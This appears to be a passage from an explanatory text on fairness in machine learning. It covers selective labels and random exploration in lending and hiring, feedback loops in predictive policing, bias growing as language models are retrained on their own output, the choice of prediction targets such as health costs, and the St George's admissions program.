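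This comparison works even if the officers rely on unrecorded impressions, because random assignment makes the two pools of applicants alike. But it provides no direct evidence about the 200 people whom even the lenient officer refused. Anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid, so the repayment rate for the whole pool could be anywhere from 68% to 88%. With the strict officer's records alone, the range would have been 54% to 94%.

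Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show when such comparisons give an exact answer. Besides random assignment, the method needs decision-makers who differ in their decisions and who affect whether an outcome is recorded without changing the outcome itself. It also assumes that people whose approval depends on which officer they get are as likely to repay, on average, as everyone else with the same recorded features. In the example, this would mean a repayment rate of 70% for the whole pool. Chen, Li and Mao consider that last assumption too strong for many uses, so they also show how to train a program using only the range of possible answers. If every officer refuses everyone in group B, comparing officers gives no information about how often that group would repay.

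### Accepting some people at random

A lender that has shut out group B can learn whether its members repay only by lending to some of them. If 1,000 of them apply and the lender approves 5% at random, it makes 50 loans, and about 40 borrowers repay. An estimate from 50 loans is typically off by about 6 percentage points, which is accurate enough to distinguish 80% from 60%. The trial earns about $500. If the lender had been right about the group, it would have lost about $500, as it expected, and could then have stopped.

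Random approval also solves the two main problems with weighting, because every applicant has some chance of a loan and no loan officer's private impression affects who gets one.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, describes earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a fixed cutoff can prevent a lender from ever finding the best policy, while a policy with some random acceptance allows it. Wei used a simplified model, in which all applicants look alike, to study how long a decision-maker should keep experimenting. If the decision-maker values early profits more than later ones, the best plan starts lenient and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. After enough bad results it permanently stops accepting people, so an unlucky start can still shut out a group that deserved loans. If the distant future counts as much as the present,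 the best plan never lowers the chance of acceptance to zero.

### Hiring as exploration

In computer science, *exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on current evidence, and *exploration* means trying a less familiar option to learn about it. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared the two approaches using 88,666 applications to a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Human recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their online applications, and the company hired only about 10% of the people it interviewed.

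The researchers trained two résumé screeners on interviews from 2016 and 2017 and applied them to the 39,947 later applications. One screener ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 15%, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another with an unusual background has an estimated chance of 10%, with an uncertainty of 5 points. The first screener would rank the familiar applicant higher. The exploring screener would give the familiar applicant a score of about 17 and the unusual one a score of about 20. Both screeners updated their estimates after every 100 applicants, and each selected as many people as the recruiters had.

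| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Screener that repeats past success | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Screener that explores | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of the later applicants were Black or Hispanic. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the programs, including the exploring screener, the programs still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

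The company never interviewed most of the applicants the screeners chose, so the screeners' hiring rates in the last column are estimates from inverse-propensity weighting. Weighting is more credible here than in many other settings, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was not in the data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to check whether recruiters had a hidden talent for spotting good candidates. If they had, the applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did no better.

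The researchers also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. Among them, those with high scores from the exploring screener were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

The study is strong evidence that a program's design can change who gets an interview without making hiring less efficient than it was. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a live trial, because the programs could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and the study measured whether the company hired applicants rather than how well they later worked. The bonus also shrinks as a program learns more about a type of applicant, so Li and colleagues note that the gain in diversity would last only if the new candidates did well. In an earlier version of the study, exploring programs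 were better at learning about simulated changes in applicants' quality over time.

### Who pays for the experiment

The exploring screener's estimated hiring rate was 5 points below the other screener's, so exploring may have led to about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews. The company also spends employees' time on the interviews. But because the number of interviews was fixed, some applicants with more familiar records lost their places to people chosen to give the program new information.

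Experimental lending can harm some of the people it is meant to help. If 50 members of group B get trial loans and 80% repay, the other 10 default, which, as Wei notes, can damage their creditworthiness. Most of the benefit goes to later applicants. The lender could limit the damage by keeping the trial loans small, but a borrower who repays a small loan might still struggle with a large one.

The case for experiments is weaker when mistakes harm people who have no say in the experiment. A court that released defendants at random would learn more about reoffending, but some of those defendants might harm others. On a child-maltreatment hotline, experimenting would mean investigating families that no call worker considers at risk. An extra blood test, by contrast, is usually a small burden on the patient, who may also benefit from it.

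Refusing to experiment also harms the members of group B who would have repaid a loan they didn't get. This harm is easy to overlook because no record shows it. A separate objection to random acceptance is that two identical applicants can get different decisions. Limiting it to applicants near the cutoff would make it easier to defend, but wouldn't help a group that the lender wrongly scores far below the cutoff.

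### Patrols and the data they produce

In a *feedback loop*, a system's decisions shape the data it is next trained on. Predictive policing is the most studied example. The software uses records of past incidents to suggest where to send patrols, which then record new incidents in those places.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching neighbourhood, and put the ball back. If the officer observes a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

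If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer should spend half the time in each. But the urn does not tend towards an equal mix of red and black balls. Its long-run mix is random, and the odds depend on the balls it started with. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run mix is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more, the share of red balls will stay at 60% on average, however long the officer collects data.

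If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B an 11% chance. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give B 11/21 of them, or 52.4%, but in the model B eventually gets all of them. When half the balls are black, 52.4% of new balls will be black. When 90% are black, 90.8% of new ones will be. The percentage of black balls is always higher among new balls than in the urn, so the urn's percentage keeps rising towards 100%. The system does favour the neighbourhood with more crime, but it ends up sending every patrol there because of a difference of one percentage point.

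Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, B gets 53.6% of patrols in this example under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 52.4%. The extreme result therefore depends on the system learning only from what officers find. This comparison assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crimes at the same rate, which often isn't true.

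In the proposed correction, the police draw a second ball after the officer discovers a crime, and they add a ball for that crime only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If 90% of the balls are red, the police keep 10% of the crimes discovered in A and 90% of those in B. The officer goes to A nine times as often, but each discovery there is a ninth as likely to be kept, so the two effects cancel out. This works like inverse-propensity weighting, except that it discards surplus records instead of giving them less weight.

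Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, where the top one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The ordinary urn, which learned only from discoveries, eventually sent it 100%, while the corrected urn settled near the right figure. The researchers then filtered the data going into a version of PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime temporarily raises the risk of more nearby. Its predictions varied wildly from run to run without the filter, but filtering made them vary around the right share, though still with a lot of noise.

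The correction cannot help a neighbourhood that officers never visit. It also works only if discoveries reflect the true crime rate. If officers in one neighbourhood record offences that they would ignore in another, adjusting for the number of visits leaves that difference in the data.

### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which brought the problem to wide attention. Lum and Isaac combined a simulated population of the city with a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. (An arrest is only a stand-in for a crime.)

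Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to find which areas it would have targeted on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. To test for feedback, they assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of recorded crimes in targeted areas by 20%, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The extra crimes steadily widened the gap between the predictions for targeted areas and those for other areas.

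Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crimes and used crime reports instead of arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Isaac replied that their records included reports that led to no arrest, and that even representative data would become skewed once patrols affected what the police recorded. Their reply supports the mechanism, but the size of the effect still depends on the 20% figure, which they assumed rather than measured.

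In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from a field trial with real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. The map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not arrests.

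In the trial, the shares of arrests that involved Black, Latino or White people did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days, either across whole divisions or inside the target areas. Total arrests in each division did not rise significantly on algorithm days, but arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' areas | Arrests in algorithm's areas | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
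|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better predictions, since the areas the algorithm selected also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime were lower in Foothill and not significantly different in the other two divisions.

These results count against the claim that any predictive system will immediately make arrests more biased. But the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it would have shown no difference if both had sent officers to the same neighbourhoods unfairly. The researchers say they could not tell whether arrests in general were biased. Switching between maps from day to day also makes a feedback loop hard to detect, because any effect that built up in the crime records could influence both kinds of map.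 The numbers inside the target areas were also small. Arrests of Black people there rose from 82 to 182 and arrests of Latino people from 67 to 112, a difference that chance and the mix of divisions could explain.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, examined the longer run by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with *hot-spot policing*, an older practice that sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. Simulated officers had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in their neighbourhood. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

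Both approaches produced feedback loops. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. By the last day, however, a hot-spot method that used a full year of data was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster, although one measure, the gap in police share, changed fastest in most settings under a hot-spot method that used one month of data. In some settings the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

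The direction of a feedback loop therefore depends on a city's records and on how people use the system. A fair evaluation compares the system with what the police would do without it. Relying on victims' reports can also bias predictions. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes.

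### Models trained on other models' output

Language models can enter a similar loop, because developers collect training text from the web and a growing share of it comes from language models. Rare material is the most likely to be lost. Suppose 2% of biographies have some unusual characteristic, and a model writes 100 new ones in the same proportions. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 will have it. If that happens and the next model learns only from those 100, the characteristic disappears permanently, much as group B disappeared from the lender's records. Researchers call the loss of variety and quality over repeated rounds of training *model collapse*.

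Existing skews can also grow. The program that Zhao and colleagues tested roughly halved the share of men among people cooking in its answers. If a developer used those answers as labels for the next program, that program would be trained on the halved share.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether this happens with gender and occupation. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 occupations. They then had the model generate new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated this for five rounds. In one version the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it generated whole biographies after being shown three real examples.

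After each round, the researchers measured how well the model identified people's occupations from real biographies. A higher gap score below means the model's success differed more between men and women in the same occupation. The last column shows the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training text | Gap score | Occupations identified | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
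| Human biographies | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| Continued openings, round 1 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
| Continued openings, round 5 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Written from examples, round 1 | 16.4 | 78.8% | 40.6% |
| Written from examples, round 5 | 13.5 | 71.7% | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual measures show a problem. The first-round results support this, especially in the version with continued openings, where the gap widened while general knowledge barely changed. The model's ability to predict its training text kept improving even later, so a developer who checked only that measure would have noticed nothing. The measure was a poor guide because the model had written the text it was predicting.

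The results from later rounds are harder to interpret. By round 5, general knowledge scores had fallen sharply in both versions, so the damage was no longer hidden. In the version written from examples, the gap score had almost returned to its starting point, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. The gap may have shrunk only because the model had become worse at recognising everyone's occupation. A separate measure of social bias doubled in the version with continued openings and rose by 40% in the other.

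The experiment used one small model and, in these rounds, trained it only on biographies it had generated, whereas commercial developers mix in other text. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which keeping enough human writing in the training data prevented or reduced model collapse. But human writing is also skewed, and training on the original biographies had already raised the gap score from 10.3 to 13.2.

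## Choosing a measurable target

Suppose a hospital has complete records on every patient and wants a program to find those who most need help. No column in the records measures need, but several approximate it, so the hospital must still decide which one the program should predict.

| Patient | Cost next year | Emergency visits | Chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, who has a planned hip operation | $30,000 | 0 | 1 |
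| Q | $12,000 | 5 | 3 |
| R | $6,000 | 1 | 6 |

If the hospital has one place to offer, it would give it to P based on cost, to Q based on emergency visits and to R based on chronic conditions. Each choice is defensible, and predicting all three columns perfectly would not show which one to use. Researchers call turning an aim into something a program can predict *problem formulation*.

### How a "good lead" became a credit score

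Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how a company they call CarCorp chose a measurable target. One of the researchers spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at the large US firm that owned CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads.

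Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed. The company had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and market research suggested that people above 500 were much more likely to get finance. Staff therefore defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500. Many of the recorded scores were ranges such as 476–525, which included scores on both sides of 500, and for these people the program's predictions were little better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

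The change of target also changed who might benefit. A program trained on dealers' decisions would have sent most people to the dealer most likely to accept them, but it would have repeated any prejudice in those decisions. The credit-score version would have dropped everyone with a score below 500, but it might have introduced dealers to people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which version is fairer. The staff never debated the choice in terms of fairness, because their decisions depended mostly on the available data and the cost of buying more. This was one unfinished project, but the researchers saw similar dynamics in other projects at the firm.

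An employer faces the same problem when it defines "good" salespeople by their sales figures because those are easy to monitor. If another target would serve the business equally well and exclude fewer members of a protected group, the disadvantage is avoidable, but a developer who considers only one target will not discover this.

### A health program that predicted cost

The best-known study of a badly chosen target is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published in 2019. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified Optum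 as the maker of the tool in the study.

The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

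The label was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year, and the software predicted it about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer checking calibration for cost would have found little wrong.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

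The two results are consistent because the hospital system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Among people with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. For example, if each condition led to $2,000 of spending in group A and $1,500 in group B, a predicted cost of $6,000 would correspond to 3 conditions in A and 4 in B. The better the program predicts cost, the more closely it reproduces this difference.

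All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have more trouble with transport, time off work or child care, and that discrimination or distrust may also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care. Their own study did not establish how much each cause contributed.

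### The same records with different labels

The researchers next trained three programs of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The programs differed only in the label they were trained to predict. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each program placed in its top 3%.

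| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program was best at finding what its own label measured. The differences in performance were modest, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Avoidable cost is also a serious candidate, because these care programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, while increasing spending on routine care.

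In a separate simulation, the researchers started with the original scores and replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically enrolled group from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used data on illnesses from the year the software was meant to predict, and no program could have that data in advance. The experiment with labels is a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the target.

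### What the doctors changed

Doctors had more information than the score alone, so they might have corrected its error. Of the patients who joined the care program, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this share with what other ways of filling the same number of places would have produced.

| How patients enter the program | Black patients |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
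| Random choice among patients with similar original scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Sickest predicted patients among those with similar original scores | 26.9% |
| Sickest predicted patients overall | 29.2% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may be an overstatement, because the difference between actual enrolment and random choice was small enough to be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the result does not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement. It is still some evidence against assuming that a human check will repair a badly chosen target, especially when the score has already determined which patients the doctor considers.

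The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients after the researchers contacted it. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the training process and the features, which still excluded race, but tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

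### Health programs since 2019

The study prompted a quick response. The AI Incident Database lists a 2019 report that New York's financial and health regulators had written to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. The researchers offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Milliman (2020), a rival vendor, tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and found no racial bias by the study's definition. Milliman was assessing its own product, but the test shows that vendors had come to feel they should make this comparison.

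Researchers have since tried to catch bad labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a tool called AEquity on health insurance claims with the same three candidate labels. The tool needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the label that minimised the bias. When the target was chronic conditions, the tool no longer measured a difference between high-risk Black and White patients.

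The number of chronic conditions is still an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, published in 2026, warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect doctors' judgement and limited resources as well as disease. If Black patients in the Obermeyer study had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the true gap was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Measurements from devices can avoid this problem, but they can also be inaccurate. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics.

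*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of US medical specialties and institutions have moved away from using race in their formulas. That reform would not have changed the program that predicted cost, because it never used race.

The law may also have become less useful against such programs. Title VI bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which the federal health department no longer uses unequal effects to determine discrimination under that law. A program that ignores race and predicts cost is more likely to fail a test of effects than a test of intent.

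It is unclear how many health programs still predict cost. The industry's progress was still an open question in June 2026, when KFF interviewed Obermeyer for *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). In November, Runquist argued in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) that AI was spreading through health care faster than the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment. He urged health systems to check for unequal treatment before they buy a tool and to demand more information from vendors.

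### Does the column measure what it claims to?

Social scientists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. They use the word *construct* for something nobody can observe directly, such as need, intelligence or teacher quality. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends testing a stand-in for a construct the way social scientists test a questionnaire.

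One test is *reliability*, which here means that a measure gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose score, calculated from students' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

A measure can also be consistently wrong. *Validity* is whether it measures what it is meant to, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven questions.

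| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | People with high incomes generally have high social status |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct, and only that? | Medical costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Few of the patients selected by predicted cost were Black, despite worse average health |
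| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Patients with equal predicted costs had unequal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers would expect? | Low income usually goes with poor health, but wealthy students are an exception |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools judged by test scores teach to the test |

Ordinary testing on held-back records doesn't show whether the target is valid. The health researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which is a test of predictive validity. Jacobs and Wallach say that validity is always a matter of degree, so the tests can expose a bad target, but someone still has to choose the target and decide which faults are acceptable for a particular use.

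Agreement between measures can be misleading if they share the same fault. Two programs that both predict arrests will probably agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that either one predicts crime.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will offend again. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest and counts false arrests as crimes.

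Suppose 10% of people commit an offence in each of two equally large districts, but the police catch 20% of offenders in district A and 40% in district B. Arrests will appear in 2% of A's records and 4% of B's. With 1,000 records from each district, the typical error from chance is about 0.4 percentage points in A and 0.6 in B. With a million records from each, it is about 0.01 and 0.02. If a program uses arrests to measure crime, the extra data make its estimates more precise, but they still show twice as much crime in B as in A, even though the true rates are equal.

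If the police caught 20% of offenders everywhere, arrests would still understate crime fivefold, but both districts would have an arrest rate of 2%. The false difference comes from unequal detection, as with unequal testing for a disease. Arrest records alone can't show that detection was unequal, because rates of 2% and 4% would also result if the police caught 20% of offenders in both districts and B had twice as many offenders. Telling the two cases apart requires data that doesn't depend on where officers look, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used to estimate drug use in Oakland, though surveys have gaps too.

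Adding features can make the problem worse. A program with no data on where people live would give everyone in this example a risk of 3%, correctly treating the districts as equal. Adding the district would make it better at predicting arrests, but it would then rank people wrongly by actual offending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of features affects which patients a program identifies in the health-cost case.

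Jacobs and Wallach argue that a program trained on arrests "can only exacerbate racist policing practices", but the argument about measurement can't establish a claim that strong. The harm depends on how much detection differs between groups. That difference is probably smaller for burglaries, which victims usually report, than for drug possession, which officers find mainly by searching people. Still, a court that relies on such a program should have evidence about the difference, and more arrest records won't provide it.

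### An accurate record of an unequal world

Sometimes the data are accurate, but people object to the conditions they describe. In 2018, women ran about 5% of the 500 largest US companies. Suresh and Guttag use this figure to illustrate historical bias and ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion of women.

If 5% of chief executives were women, a page of 20 pictures would contain one woman on average. If the search engine picked chief executives at random, about 36% of pages would contain no women. If it picked the most typical ones, it might never show a woman.

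One reason to match the real figure is that a page that was half women could mislead people into thinking that large companies had solved a problem they had barely begun to address. Another is that it limits a technology company's power. Anyone can check the figure of 5%, but a figure of 20% or 50% would reflect the company's own idea of how the world should look, and the company might take the same freedom with political subjects.

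One reason to depart from the actual proportions is that someone searching for a picture for a presentation wants an example rather than a statistic. With 25 women among 500 chief executives, a search engine could fill the page with women without showing anything false. Pictures may also influence who seems suited to a job, and so help to preserve the inequality they depict. Jacobs and Wallach argue more generally that measurements shape the world as well as describe it.

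Unadjusted image search results may not match the world either. A search engine ranks published photographs and may learn from users' clicks. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which image searches for jobs such as CEO produced fewer pictures of women. A company that wanted its results to reflect reality would also have to choose which population to match, since the share of women in a job may differ in small companies or other countries.

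Whether a program should copy the existing record depends on its use. If someone asks what share of large companies women run, the program should give the real figure. A page of pictures need not match that figure as closely. The case for copying the record is weakest for a program that decides who sees advertisements for executive jobs, because a record of who got those jobs doesn't show who could do them.

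An accurate prediction can also serve an objectionable aim. Passi and Barocas describe how US universities predict which applicants a discount would persuade to enrol. Instead of giving a poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers tuition, a university could split the money into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students. Those students would each pay $15,000 a year, together bringing in $240,000 over four years. The predictions could be right for every applicant. A university that sought the most diverse class with a given graduation rate would use different predictions and admit different people.

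Departing from the record also has risks. If a lender deliberately understates a group's risk of default, some people will get loans they can't repay. It is usually better to keep the prediction accurate and adjust the decision openly, for example by subsidising the loan. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about values become less accessible to the people affected when developers express them only in mathematics. An open adjustment at least gives those people something they can dispute. This approach is harder to apply to image search because choosing the pictures is itself the decision.

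### Are some targets objective?

A developer might accept all this for need or quality and still say that some targets are plain facts, such as whether a borrower defaults or a patient dies. Neither outcome depends on a manager's opinion of the person.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that measures "creditworthiness" by the probability of missing a loan payment. This measure depends on how late a payment must be before the bank counts it as a default. A borrower who pays six weeks late has defaulted under a 30-day cutoff but not a 90-day one. The 30-day cutoff will count more people with irregular pay as defaulting, even if they eventually repay everything.

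A loan's interest rate also affects whether the borrower defaults. Repaying $10,000 over a year takes about $879 a month at 10% interest and $975 at 30%. Someone who can spare $900 a month will repay the loan at 10% but default at 30%. If a bank has charged one group higher interest, its default records partly reflect the rates it charged.

Death is a much stronger candidate, because two people who check whether a patient is alive will almost always agree. Developers still have to choose where and over what period to count deaths. The intensive-care program that Chen and colleagues tested predicted death in hospital, so a patient who went home and died the next day would count as a survivor.

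The measured outcome can also depend on treatment. Suppose doctors give pneumonia patients with asthma intensive care immediately, so fewer of them die. A program trained to predict deaths would rate these patients as low-risk. If the hospital then sent low-risk patients home, it would withdraw the care that had kept them alive. The death records are correct, but they measure risk under the usual treatment, and the hospital needs to know the risk without it.

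Measurement always involves assumptions, so Jacobs and Wallach object to the description of COMPAS as an "objective method." Even measuring height requires deciding whether people should take off their shoes, and a wheelchair user's standing height is the wrong measure for designing a kitchen. No target is free of choices, but "objective" can also mean that different people who apply the same definition reach the same answer. In that sense, death is far more objective than a rating of someone's health. This is an advantage because outsiders can check the labels and find mistakes.

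The advantage does not extend to everything the label stands for. Obermeyer and colleagues note that judging hospitals by their death rates penalises those that serve poor or non-White populations, whose patients may arrive sicker. Even if every hospital counts its deaths correctly, the ranking can place a hospital that gives better care below one that gives worse care.

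## Human judgements used as the right answer

In many training sets, the labels are people's judgements, such as a selector's decision to reject an applicant or a moderator's decision that a message is offensive. A program trained on such labels learns to predict what the judge would decide, even when the judge is wrong.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a college, and 50 in each group have an exam mark of at least 60, which is enough to cope with the course. The selectors interview everyone from A with 60 or more but require 70 from B, which shuts out 20 of B's 50 capable applicants. Accuracy is usually measured by agreement with the selectors' decisions, so a program that copies both rules scores 100%, while one that requires 60 from everybody scores only 90% because its 20 fairer decisions are counted as mistakes.

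The effects of an assessor's changing moods largely cancel out over thousands of records, but a consistent prejudice doesn't, and training can spread it to more applicants. Suppose a third of the assessors take 15 points off every applicant from B, and the college assigns applicants to assessors at random. A program trained on all the marks, without knowing who gave them, will take 5 points off everyone from B, including the two-thirds who would have had a fair assessor.

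### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 a year and rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues made those decisions and wrote rules to imitate them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently. In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded the same applicants, and their grades agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

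Franglen adjusted the program until its output matched past judgements, which is what training does, although he worked out the rules by hand rather than through machine learning in the modern sense. As Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the program introduced no new bias but reflected the bias already in the system.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) how he found this out. In November 1986 he came across an administrator, William Evans, running the program and asked him to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and a higher score was worse. Evans told him the first version would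 get an interview and the second would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports from the official inquiry, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman.

According to Collier, Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Some staff reviewed the program and noticed that it took names and birthplaces into account. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, which was the source of the program's bias.

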